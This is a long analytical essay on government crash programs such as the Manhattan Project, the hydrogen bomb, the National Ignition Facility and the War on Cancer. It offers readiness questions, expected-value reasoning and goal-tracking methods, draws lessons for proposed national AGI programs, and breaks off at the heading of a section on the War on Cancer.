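# Government crash programs that outran their science, and their lessons for national AGI programs

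## What a crash program is and which programs are compared

A crash program is a government-directed research effort that spends heavily to develop a specified technology by an early date. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Governments have since tried the same method on the hydrogen bomb, nuclear-powered aircraft, cancer, missile defense, intelligent computers, fusion, brain simulation and vaccines. Some of these programs delivered what their sponsors had promised, while others spent money for a decade or longer on a goal that nobody then knew how to reach.

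### Scientific and engineering uncertainty

Every technology depends on a scientific base, meaning the established effects, theory and measurements behind its design. For the atomic bomb, that base was nuclear fission. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938. Within months, physicists in several countries had shown that each fission releases extra neutrons, which can split more nuclei.

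The Manhattan Project therefore faced mostly engineering uncertainty, which means not knowing how to build a design known to be possible. Its engineers knew they needed uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions readily, but not which method would separate enough of it from ordinary uranium. The hydrogen bomb program faced scientific uncertainty, which means not knowing whether any design can work. When President Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue in January 1950, physicists had no design they could show would ignite, and they did not know whether one was possible.

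The historian Alex Wellerstein calculates in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) that the factories at Hanford and Oak Ridge, which made the bomb's fuel, consumed around 80% of the Manhattan Project's money. Los Alamos, the center of its scientific research, took 4%. A government can buy factories more or less to order, but when a program depends on a physical effect that nobody has found, nobody can say in advance what finding it will cost or whether it exists.

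The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because even a program with a solid scientific base can run into new science. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that their plutonium would go off too early in the simple bomb design they had planned for it, and they had to develop a much more difficult design.

### The ten programs

The table below takes its Manhattan Project figures from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009). The entry on the nuclear aircraft follows *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963) by GAO, Congress's audit office, and the cancer funding comes from *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016) by Fred Hutch, a Seattle cancer center. The other costs are commonly quoted round figures. None of the costs are adjusted for inflation.

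| Program | Sponsor | Dates | Cost | Declared goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US Army Corps of Engineers | 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | An atomic bomb | Tested and used in 1945 |
| Hydrogen bomb | US Atomic Energy Commission | 1950–52 | No agreed separate figure | A bomb powered by fusion | Full-scale test in November 1952 |
| Nuclear aircraft | Atomic Energy Commission and US Air Force | 1946–61 | About $1 billion | A nuclear-powered military airplane | No nuclear-powered flight, no prototype |
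| War on Cancer | US National Cancer Institute | From 1971 | Nearly $1.6 billion over the first three years | To conquer cancer | No general cure; better understanding and some treatments |
| Fifth Generation | Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry | 1982–92 | About ¥54 billion | Computers that reason with knowledge | Working prototypes, little commercial use |
| Strategic Computing | DARPA, the US military's research agency | 1983–93 | About $1 billion | Machine intelligence for military use | Faster computers, no general machine intelligence |
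| Strategic Defense Initiative | US Department of Defense | 1983–93 | About $30 billion | A shield against nuclear missiles | No shield deployed |
| National Ignition Facility | US Department of Energy | Built 1997–2009 | About $3.5 billion to build | Fusion yielding more energy than the laser delivers | Missed its 2012 target, succeeded in 2022 |
| Human Brain Project | European Commission | 2013–23 | About €600 million | A computer simulation of the human brain | No such simulation; shared data and tools |
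| Operation Warp Speed | US health and defense departments | 2020–21 | More than $12 billion | 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, the first by January 2021 | Two vaccines authorized in December 2020, doses slower than planned |

Even a simple-looking entry such as a cost overrun depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. Wellerstein puts the Manhattan Project's overrun at five times its estimate, measured from the $400 million that the science administrator Vannevar Bush gave President Roosevelt in December 1942. The Congressional Research Service starts from an earlier figure of about $148 million, which makes the overrun nearly fifteenfold.

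### How the cases were chosen, and what they can show

Each of the ten programs had a state sponsor, a technology specified in advance and pressure to develop it quifckly, and each left enough records to reconstruct what its managers knew when they committed the money. The National Ignition Facility and the Human Brain Project fit this description less well, since they ran more like ordinary large science projects with ambitious deadlines. Eight of the ten programs are American. None are Soviet or Chinese, and programs from those countries might well look different.

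The sample is biased toward spectacular successes and spectacular failures, because those are the programs people remember. A program that an agency quietly ended after three years leaves little for historians to work with, although its managers may have made the best decision of all. The cases also influenced one another, so the ten programs provide fewer than ten independent observations. American officials launched Strategic Computing partly in answer to Japan's Fifth Generation, and many Manhattan Project physicists went on to work on the hydrogen bomb.

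Hindsight is a further problem, because a scientific base is much easier to recognize once the technology works. Historians can now say that the physics of the atomic bomb was in place by the end of the 1930s, but the officials responsible could not see this so clearly. Roosevelt's government set up a small Uranium Committee in 1939, which worked for several years that Wellerstein describes as not very productive. Encouraging calculations from Britain then persuaded Washington to scale up the work.

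Verdicts on these programs also depend on when they are made. The same table compiled in 2015 would have listed the National Ignition Facility as a failure. And several sponsors changed a program's declared goal while it was running, so the same record can count as a success or a failure depending on which goal is used.

Ten cases chosen this way cannot establish a success rate for crash programs. They can show that an outcome is possible, such as a government spending money on an airplane for fifteen years without building a prototype. They can also show the sequence of decisions that led to it, which is more useful to someone who has to approve the next program.

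### "A Manhattan Project for"

Political debate draws on far fewer cases, usually only the Manhattan Project. Using Google's database of digitized books, Wellerstein charted how often American writers used the phrases "a Manhattan Project for" and "a new Manhattan Project". Both were rare during the Cold War and became more common only after the Soviet Union fell. The chart shows the phrases' relative frequency in books, not the number of proposals. Wellerstein also had a rougher measure, a Google news alert, which around 2013 turned up another call for a new Manhattan Project almost every week. The proposed projects covered AIDS, solar power, thorium reactors, cybersecurity, nutritional supplements and the protection of the island of Manhattan from rising seas.

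President Nixon was already making the comparison to the atomic bomb project in 1971, when he asked Congress to turn "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" against cancer. *Mission Possible?*, a history of the campaign by the cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering, quotes the line.

In most of these appeals, "Manhattan Project" means little more than urgency and a lot of public money. Wellerstein points out that the real project was secret and that its managers deliberately kept Congress uninformed. Its purpose shifted from deterring a German bomb to using an American one on Japan. At its peak it employed nearly one in every thousand Americans, and most of these workers did not know what they were making. Wellerstein also suggests that politicians rarely cite the War on Cancer as a model because cancer still kills so many people that the program looks like a failure,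 whatever researchers learned from it. This is selection bias, because the programs that come to mind in political speech are the ones that ended well.

### Three views of what crash programs do

Nixon assumed in his appeal that urgency can produce missing science. This is a reasonable view, because a deadline and a large budget draw able people away from other problems, bring them together and pay for experiments that no ordinary grant would cover. The best example is the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in early 1951, about a year after Truman's order. It is much harder to establish whether the order brought the idea forward or the idea would have come anyway.

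Many scientists at the time of the cancer campaign thought the opposite, that money spent before the science exists is mostly wasted. Cook recalls in a blog post that the cancer researcher Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws. Casadevall and Fang (2016) generalize this objection in *Moonshot Science*, arguing that large research drives succeed when earlier generations have already worked out the basic science, leaving a problem that engineers can solve. Apollo had Newtonian physics and German rocketry. AIDS researchers had decades of work on retroviruses, and the first effective drug, approved in 1987, was a compound that chemists had made in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment.

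Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson reached a similar position from the study of social policy. They argued in *Nature* in 2008 that research is most likely to solve a problem when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists, according to *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, Arizona State University's summary of their article. Vaccines are such a core, but the teaching of reading has none, and a century of research has produced no method that is clearly better than the rest. Where a core is missing, Sarewitz and Nelson would still fund research but have governments describe it as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure. A government that did so could not also promise an early result, as a crash program must.

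Critics of early spending say it distorts a field as well as wasting money. Researchers go where the funding is, and a program can end in lock-in, meaning dependence on one technical approach after better ones have appeared or could have been tried. Virologists complained that the federal search for a human cancer virus had sent everyone in the same direction and shut out its critics.

A more forgiving view is that by-products, the useful results of a program other than its declared aim, make up for missed goals. Casadevall and Fang hold this view as well as their rule about basic science. They credit the War on Cancer with knowledge that later produced new drugs and sped up the response to HIV, and they conclude that pursuing very ambitious goals carries little risk.

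Their evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the by-products they list, among them medical isotopes, weather satellites and fast gene sequencing, came from programs that reached their goals. The War on Cancer is their one clear example of a program that missed its goal but still produced useful by-products. They also don't ask what the same money would have produced in ordinary research grants, which is the comparison a budget office would want. *The Beauty and the Beast*, a 2021 essay on large neuroscience projects, is more candid about this. It credits the Human Brain Project and its Swiss predecessor with a large body of shared data, but concedes that nobody can know what would have happened without the two projects.

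The disagreement is partly testable. If urgency produces science, researchers inside the program should have discovered the decisive effects after launch, and sooner than outsiders were finding them. If success depends on readiness, those effects should already have been known when the successful programs began. The claim about by-products is the hardest to check, because no one can observe what the money would have produced if spent elsewhere.

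### The call for a national AGI program, and the case against analogy

These questions matter now because governments are considering crash programs again. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, and a program's goal would vary with them. In February 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The Department of Energy now leads the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

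In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an essay from about 2019, Martin and Halina think that comparing AI to the atomic bomb program mainly lends AI projects the prestige of a famous success. They list five differences. The bomb's builders inherited finished science and had a tightly constrained problem. Emigration from Europe and wartime conscription had gathered the world's experts in one place. The budget was unprecedented, and fear of a Nazi bomb drove the work.

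Parts of Martin and Halina's argument are out of date. They wrote that no AI initiative came near the Manhattan Project's cost, which they put at $30 billion in current money. By early 2026 investment in AI data centers had passed $400 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of nuclear and AI specialists. Officials now also speak of AI with considerable wartime urgency. But the points that bear on whether a crash program could work, those about finished science and a constrained problem, do not depend on budgets or urgency. Everyone who watched the first atomic test in July 1945 knew that it had succeeded, whereas Martin and Halina doubt that researchers would agree on when they had built AGI.

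Another difference is who builds the technology. Several participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting objected that talk of a new Manhattan Project hides the fact that private companies, not the US government, are the main builders of advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service had raised a related problem about energy research. Between 1974 and 2008 the United States spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on new energy technologies, nearly as much as on the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined, but most observers rate the results lower. The government was the only customer for a bomb or a moon rocket and could define success for itself, whereas energy technologies had to be clean, varied and cheap enough to sell.

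The fullest defense of the nuclear analogy is Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz accepts the usual objections that AI is a general-purpose technology, software is hard to detect, private firms lead, and experts disagree about the dangers. But Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts, widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, and warn against what failed before. People can also learn from working out exactly why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

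That is a fair point, though Hatz's method favors it. The review excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or making recommendations for AI, so it was less likely to include outright skeptics. It also deals mostly with how states controlled nuclear technology, and much less with how they managed the research. A reviewer with a budget to approve can more safely use history as a source of questions, such as what the scientists already knew when funding began, and look for the answers in evidence from the new program.

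## Testing whether the science is ready before committing

An official deciding whether to approve a crash program usually cannot judge the science alone, and the scientists who can judge it often have a stake in the answer. A fixed set of questions helps because the scientists have to answer by pointing to particular experiments and calculations.

### From three rules to four questions

Besides the rule about an existing technical core, Sarewitz and Nelson's 2008 article gives two others for recognizing problems that research can solve quickly. One is that the technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect linking the problem to its solution. A vaccine deals with almost everything that determines whether a person catches the disease, so it works even in an American health system that they call "notoriously dysfunctional", according to Arizona State University. The other is that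 people can judge the results by criteria that hardly anyone disputes. When the benefit is plain, doctors, parents, insurers and regulators can work together without settling their other disagreements.

Sarewitz and Nelson wrote these rules for social problems, and a program to build a machine that does not exist yet needs more specific ones. Vaccination began with folk wisdom and trial and error rather than theory, which was possible because a doctor could try it on one patient and see what happened. Nobody can try out a hydrogen bomb that way, so its sponsor needs theory to predict from small experiments how the full-size device will behave.

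Engineers measure readiness with the scale of technology readiness levels, which NASA devised in the 1970s and many agencies have since adopted. At level 1 someone has observed the basic principle, at level 3 a laboratory has a proof of concept, at level 6 a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in real use. To place a technology on the scale, a program's advocates must name the hardest test it has passed. But the scale does not give the odds or the cost of reaching the next level, and a technology can stay at level 3 forever.

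A high score for the hardware can also obscure weaknesses in the science. The laser at the National Ignition Facility, built to set off fusion in a capsule of hydrogen fuel, exceeded its specifications, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* The fuel still failed to ignite by the 2012 deadline.

Four questions cover most of what a sponsor needs to know:

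1. Has anyone shown the effect at small scale?
2. Does theory predict what happens at larger scale? Predictions made before an experiment count for much more than models adjusted to fit it afterwards.
3. Is there an agreed measure of success?
4. Can the researchers list the remaining unknowns, and name an experiment or calculation that would settle each one?

The questions about small-scale effects and theory let a reviewer check whether the rule on cause and effect is met. The question about success is almost the same as Sarewitz and Nelson's own rule. The list of unknowns is an addition meant to capture what a readiness level leaves out. The economists Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz have also adapted the original rules, turning them into a screening step in a longer process of choosing technologies.

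A program can go ahead without a clear yes to all four questions, but each "no" should change what the sponsor funds. If nobody has shown the effect, the sponsor should fund small experiments. If theory fails between one scale and the next, an intermediate machine may be more useful than a full-size one.

### The Manhattan Project

Physicists could answer most of these questions about the atomic bomb before the government committed most of the money. A good university laboratory could reproduce fission on a bench, and Wellerstein describes the project as starting from "literally table-top science in 1939".

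In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Birmingham, England, wrote a short memorandum on how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. A chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape through the surface of the metal. A larger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. Above a certain mass, called the critical mass, fission produces neutrons faster than they escape, and the reaction keeps growing.

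Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass at about 600 grams. The modern figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, roughly eighty times more. Their estimate was low largely because they overestimated how readily a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. The mistake did not affect the decision, because either figure meant an airplane could carry the bomb, whereas earlier estimates for ordinary uranium had run to tons. Theory has to be accurate enough for the decision at hand, which may require much less accuracy than an engineer will eventually need.

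On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of graphite and uranium. As the pile grew, they measured how the neutron count rose and predicted, almost to the layer, when the reaction would sustain itself. Bush's letter to Roosevelt with the $400 million estimate is dated two weeks later, December 16, although the Army had begun acquiring land at Oak Ridge in the autumn, before the test. The pile showed that a reactor could work, and so could make plutonium. It did not show that a bomb would work, because a bomb depends on much faster reactions in much purer material.

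The remaining unknowns were serious, but the scientists could list them. They did not know the best way to separate uranium, so they pursued several methods. They also did not know whether plutonium from a large reactor would behave like the tiny samples they had made in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. This mattered because their first plutonium bomb design was a gun that fired one piece of the metal into another. The pieces take about a thousandth of a second to come together, and a stray neutron in that time sets off the reaction too early, greatly weakening the explosion.

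Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos measured how often plutonium nuclei split on their own and release such neutrons. When the first reactor-made samples arrived in spring 1944, the rate was far too high, because long exposure in a reactor produces another form, plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously. Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun in July and reorganized around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The program recovered within a year, partly because one group was already measuring this rate and another had been studying implosion since 1943.

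### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb looked much weaker on the same questions. It draws energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and physicists planned to start the reaction with a fission bomb. The fuel was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Because deuterium is hard to ignite, the design also needed some tritium, an even heavier and very scarce form, to help start the fusion.

Work on the hydrogen bomb had gone slowly since the war. According to the Nuclear Museum, a 1946 conference judged the Super design "workable" on the whole. But researchers could not study fusion in bulk in a laboratory, because only a nuclear explosion would produce the necessary heat.

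After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to develop the Super at high priority. The General Advisory Committee (1949), under J. Robert Oppenheimer, opposed this, mainly on moral and strategic grounds, but its report also includes a careful technical account. The committee found that no experiment short of an actual test would add much confidence in a given design, and that theory would leave considerable doubt because the conditions were so unfamiliar. The design was also too vague for any cost estimate.

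The committee listed what remained to be done: obtain tritium, reduce the uncertainties in the theory, engineer the promising designs, and test whether a fission bomb would ignite a mixture of deuterium and tritium. So the Super had a clear measure of success and a list of unknowns, but no small-scale demonstration and no theory that anyone trusted.

The Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that it could not settle the question alone (its report is in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*). Truman gave his order on January 31, 1950.

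In the following months the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated the ignition of the Super with slide rules and found that it would need several times more tritium than Teller had assumed. This was a severe problem because a neutron in a reactor can make either one atom of tritium or one atom of plutonium, which is about eighty times heavier. Each kilogram of tritium therefore meant giving up roughly 80 kilograms of plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. Later that year Ulam and Fermi calculated that even with enough tritium, the burning would probably die out before it spread through the deuterium.

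Seven months after Truman's order, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that it was "still impossible to say whether or not any thermonuclear weapon is feasible". The laboratory blamed a shortage of people for the slow progress on theory and hoped that new high-speed computers would help.

A different design solved the problem. Early in 1951 Ulam proposed using the energy of one bomb to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel before igniting it, and Teller saw that x-rays from the first bomb could do the compressing. Nuclei in dense fuel collide more often, so the fuel burns before it flies apart. In May 1951 a test in the Pacific ignited a small amount of deuterium and tritium, the last item on the committee's list, and in November 1952 the first full-scale device exploded with the force of about ten million tons of TNT. Predictions were still poor in 1954,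 when the Castle Bravo test released about two and a half times the energy its designers had expected.

The order probably did speed things up in one way, by putting more people and computing time onto calculations that exposed a bad design. Physicists who have given up on one design are more likely to look for another. But the calculations and the new idea cost very little by the standards of a weapons program. The expensive part of the 1950 response was a set of reactors at Savannah River, which the government ordered partly to make tritium. The 1951 design needed far less tritium than the Super, and the reactors were worth having mainly because they could also make plutonium.

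### The National Ignition Facility

The answers for the National Ignition Facility (NIF) were mixed, which makes it more typical of the proposals reviewers see. NIF is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder called a hohlraum, which gives off x-rays. The x-rays blow away the surface of a capsule about two millimeters wide and drive the rest inward, until the deuterium and tritium inside begin to fuse. If the fuel is hot and dense enough, helium nuclei from the first reactions heat the surrounding fuel and the burn spreads by itself, which physicists call ignition.

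Livermore had approached the problem in steps. *The Future of Ignition* (2025), in the lab's magazine S&TR, traces its lasers from Janus, which produced fusion with 10 joules of energy in 1974, to Nova, which from 1986 could deliver 40,000 joules of ultraviolet light. Each machine exposed problems that the previous one had not. For example, experiments on Shiva in the late 1970s showed that infrared light created fast electrons that heated the fuel too early. NIF was to deliver 1.8 million joules, 45 times as much as Nova.

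At the time of this jump, earlier lasers had produced fusion, but nobody had seen the fuel heat itself in a laboratory. Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016) reports that this happened only after 2012. Fermi could watch his pile approach the threshold and work out where it lay, but NIF's designers had to estimate theirs with computer models checked against results from much weaker lasers.

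The Energy Department did set a readiness test in 1990, when it drew up twelve technical milestones for Nova to reach before the department built anything larger. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997), which examined the results shortly before construction, shows how a design change can undo earlier passes on such a test. When the department approved the project in 1994, a review panel had judged eight milestones met. The designers then found that plasma from the hohlraum's plastic lining would spoil the implosion, so they switched to a gas-filled version. In the new experiments the laser light bent and scattered more than before, and Nova no longer met several milestones it had met earlier.

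Another milestone called for compressing capsules to as little as a twentieth of their original radius. Nova had reached a tenth in the planned geometry, and NIF would need between a twenty-fifth and a thirty-fifth.

The reviewers attributed Nova's result to its having too few beams to squeeze a capsule evenly. Three-dimensional calculations reproduced the result, and a different hohlraum shape had reached a twenty-fourth. The reviewers judged that completing this milestone would not add enough confidence to justify a delay, and concluded that ignition "will likely be achieved, but cannot be guaranteed".

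That was a fair reading of the evidence, but by 2009 the facility's supporters were promising ignition with near certainty, and they set a deadline of September 2012. The best computer codes had predicted ignition or at least strong self-heating, but a 2012 review for the Department of Energy put the main measure of progress at a tenth of the value needed for a one-megajoule yield. The official Chris Deeney admitted that the schedule had assumed the codes were a good guide, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition*.

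A longer test on Nova might not have prevented this. The most important errors concerned conditions that only a laser of NIF's size could create, so finding them arguably required building NIF. The clearer mistake was setting a deadline for ignition. As the deadline approached, another review panel said such deadlines were often unrealistic for discovery science, as quoted in Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone*. The sponsors could have paid for the same laser and described ignition as a possible result.

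Progress after 2012 came from many modest changes. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) credits better diagnostics, detailed three-dimensional simulations, smoother capsules and more laser energy. Near the threshold, small improvements had large effects. In 2021 the team made the capsule slightly smaller and narrowed the laser entrance holes from 3.64 to 3.1 millimeters, so that more of the energy reached the capsule.

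| Experiment | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | about 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

Gain is the fusion energy divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. It excludes the electricity that runs the laser, about 300 megajoules a shot, so even the record gain is far below what a power plant would need. The 2021 experiment also shows why a sponsor should settle the measure of success early. Livermore counts it as "scientific ignition" because the fuel reached the required temperature and density, although the fuel released less energy than the laser supplied. *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* (Kritcher, 2023) notes that the December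 2022 shot met every definition in use.

The April 2025 record still stands. An October 2025 experiment that exposed plutonium samples to fusion neutrons yielded 3.6 megajoules (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Debris has since damaged the laser's optics, and the laboratory has temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 megajoules. In April 2026, NNSA, the Energy Department agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, approved an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules (NNSA, 2026). Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, expects the upgraded laser to operate from 2032, given enough funding, and to produce yields of more than 30 megajoules. That yield is again predicted for a laser energy the machine has never reached, though 2.6 megajoules is less than 20% above its previous maximum.

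### What a test is worth

Testing takes time and money, and a government in a hurry may prefer to start building. Suppose a program costs $10 billion, and the technology has a 30% chance of working and would be worth $40 billion if it did. Building without testing first is then worth 0.3 × $40 billion − $10 billion = $2 billion on average.

Now suppose a $1 billion experiment can show for certain whether the technology works. The government always pays for the experiment but builds only if the technology works, which has a 30% chance. The average value is 0.3 × (40 − 10) − 1 = $8 billion. The test quadruples the program's value because it avoids a 70% chance of wasting $10 billion.

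Testing takes time, though, and a late weapon or vaccine may be worth less. If the delay reduces the prize from $40 billion to $20 billion, testing first is worth 0.3 × (20 − 10) − 1 = $2 billion, the same as not testing. With these numbers, skipping the test is better only if the delay cuts the prize by more than half.

Real tests reject some technologies that would have worked and pass some that will not. In the table below, the costs and odds are unchanged, and the government builds only if the technology passes.

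| Chance of passing a technology that works | Chance of passing one that does not | Value of testing first ($ billion) | Loss of prize from delay that makes skipping the test better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8.0 | More than 50% |
| 90% | 20% | 5.7 | More than 34% |
| 80% | 30% | 4.1 | More than 22% |
| 70% | 40% | 2.5 | More than 6% |

A fairly unreliable test is still worth running if it is quick. But the less reliable the test is, the less delay a sponsor should accept, and a test like the one in the bottom row is hardly worth waiting for.

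A test is also worth less when the technology is already likely to work. If the chance of success is 90%, a perfect $1 billion test only breaks even on average, because it has a one in ten chance of saving $10 billion. The Manhattan Project was in roughly this position by 1943. Its leaders had good reason to think a bomb was possible and believed Germany might build one first, so it made sense to build factories while the measurements continued.

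The hydrogen bomb was harder to test at a reasonable price. In the example, even a perfect test is worth buying only if it costs less than $7 billion, and the General Advisory Committee thought that only an actual explosion would settle the matter. Ulam and Everett's calculations cost little, but they tested only one design. A government that had treated their result as a final "no" to the hydrogen bomb would have rejected a technology that worked two years later. A sponsor should therefore ask exactly what a failed test rules out, because it is often right to stop work on one design when stopping all research on the goal would be a mistake.

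The calculation also assumes that the sponsor commits to the whole program at once. In practice a sponsor can build in stages and stop partway, which makes early testing somewhat less valuable if the sponsor is willing to stop.

### When experts misjudge readiness

Someone has to supply the 30% figure, and the obvious objection is that experts are bad at making such estimates. They err in both directions. In the early 1960s John Nuckolls, later Livermore's director, predicted that ignition would take about 1,000 joules of laser energy, according to the laboratory's current director in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), but it took about two million.

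In 1995 the laser physicist Stephen Bodner predicted that instabilities would prevent ignition at NIF, and in 2016 he declared himself vindicated. Uneven implosions had indeed been a large part of the trouble, but the facility overcame them in 2022. The official 2016 review was more careful, and its forecast held up well. It called ignition unlikely within two years and uncertain within five on the laser as it then stood, according to Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start* (2016).

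The General Advisory Committee's 1949 report on the hydrogen bomb is a harder example, because people can cite it for either kind of error. The committee gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. In an annex to the same report, six of its members wrote that it was by no means certain that anyone could develop the weapon at all. The two statements are consistent, since a chance of, say, 60% is far from certainty.

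The United States had a working device in three years, so the forecast came true, but through a design the committee did not know about. The design it had described never worked. The committee was in effect betting that determined physicists would think of something. Such a bet can be reasonable, but it gives a sponsor very little to check along the way. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, judges the committee basically correct, but that judgment concerns its advice to hold back, not its estimate of the technical odds.

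The case for testing is stronger when estimates of the odds are unreliable. In the example, going straight ahead is worth $2 billion if the chance of success is 30%, but loses $2 billion if it is 20%. A sponsor would need to know the odds to within a few percentage points, which nobody could have done for the hydrogen bomb or NIF. With a perfect test, the program is worth $5 billion at 20% and $11 billion at 40%, so it is worthwhile even if the sponsor misjudges the odds within that range.

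Experts have also been better at naming the unknowns than at guessing the odds. In 1997 the National Research Council identified two main threats to ignition. Laser light could interact with plasma in the hohlraum and make the x-rays weak or uneven, and instabilities could develop in the collapsing capsule. Fifteen years later the Energy Department's reviewers blamed slow or uneven implosions and the mixing of capsule material into the fuel, largely the same problems. The Manhattan Project's scientists also knew that they needed to measure spontaneous fission. The 1949 committee did less well because it took the basic design of the Super for granted when it listed the remaining work. A reviewer can guard against this by asking which items on the list would still matter if the preferred design failed.

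The main weakness of such tests is that the people who interpret them often depend on the program. Even the National Research Council, an outside body, saw good reasons to proceed after a milestone was missed. In 2010 GAO found a more direct problem at NIF, where the committee reviewing the ignition work took direction from Livermore's director and reported to him. The committee therefore might not give candid advice, and it would mostly examine decisions after the laboratory had made them. A sponsor can avoid both problems by appointing the reviewers itself and having them write down, before the experiment, which result would count as a failure.

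## Fixing the goal and tracking how it changes

A sponsor should decide in advance what would count as failure for the whole program, as well as for each experiment. Otherwise, it is hard to tell ten years later whether managers changed the goal because they learned something or because they were going to miss it.

### Writing a goal that can fail

Outsiders can tell whether a program has missed its goal if the goal names an observable result, a deadline, and a measure that nobody may change afterwards. President Kennedy's 1961 goal of landing a man on the moon and bringing him back before the decade ended hardly needed a separate measure, because anyone with a television could see whether it had happened. "Conquering cancer" is much vaguer, since it could mean curing every patient, preventing every case, or making the disease less deadly.

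In the 1980s, the US National Cancer Institute set a better goal, which was to halve cancer mortality by 2000. Its planners chose to measure mortality by the age-adjusted death rate, which is the rate the country would have if its mix of old and young people had stayed as it was in 1980. The plan, excerpted in The Cancer Letter's July 1985 article *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report*, also had intermediate targets. It aimed to cut the share of adults who smoked from 34% to 15% and raise the share of women aged 40 to 70 having a yearly mammogram from 15% to 80%. The planners assumed steady gains in treatment and no major breakthroughs. A reviewer could therefore have checked after five years whether the plan was on course.

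The goal still had a loophole because the institute promised a rate 50% below the one *projected* for 2000, not the current one. Suppose the current rate is 185 deaths per 100,000 people and forecasters expect 210 by 2000. The target is then 105, which is 43% below the current rate. If somebody later raises the forecast to 240, the target becomes 120, which is only 35% below it. A goal set against a forecast should state the forecast as a number.

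### Four ways to change a goal

Goal redefinition means replacing a program's stated goal with another while the program continues. The table illustrates its four main forms with invented changes to a goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000.

| Kind of change | What the sponsor does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | Keeps part of the goal | Halve the death rate among people under 50 by 2000 |
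| Postponing | Keeps the goal and moves the date | Halve the death rate by 2015 |
| Substituting means for ends | Promises an activity or tool that was supposed to produce the result | Screen 80% of women for breast cancer by 2000 |
| Relabeling | Changes the description, or what the old words mean | "Make cancer a manageable disease" by 2000 |

Replacing a goal with a means of achieving it is the easiest change to miss, because the new target is often sensible and easy to count. For example, a health service can meet its screening target without reducing deaths.

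Changing a design is a different matter. When Los Alamos gave up its plutonium gun in 1944, it still had to deliver a bomb.

### Keeping a change log

A sponsor can log each change to the goal, recording the old and new wording, the date, who decided, what they had learned, and whether the program still reports results on the old measure.

The US government's Healthy People program, which sets national health targets for each decade, has kept a similar record. In the midcourse review of the program's targets for 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services printed each objective as first published, then with deletions struck through and additions underlined, and then as revised.

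The 1995 review for Healthy People 2000 also explains why officials changed particular targets. They rightly narrowed the target for breast cancer screening to women aged 50 and older, because trials had found that regular screening cut deaths by about a third among women aged 50 to 69 but had shown no definite benefit for women in their forties. They also said that a randomized trial showing a statistically significant reduction in deaths would justify recommending screening for younger women.

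A change of goal counts as learning if it follows a finding that would have persuaded someone with no stake in the program to make it. It counts as a retreat if the sponsor drops a goal the program is failing to meet, offers no such finding and stops reporting the old measure. Many changes combine elements of both.

### The War on Cancer

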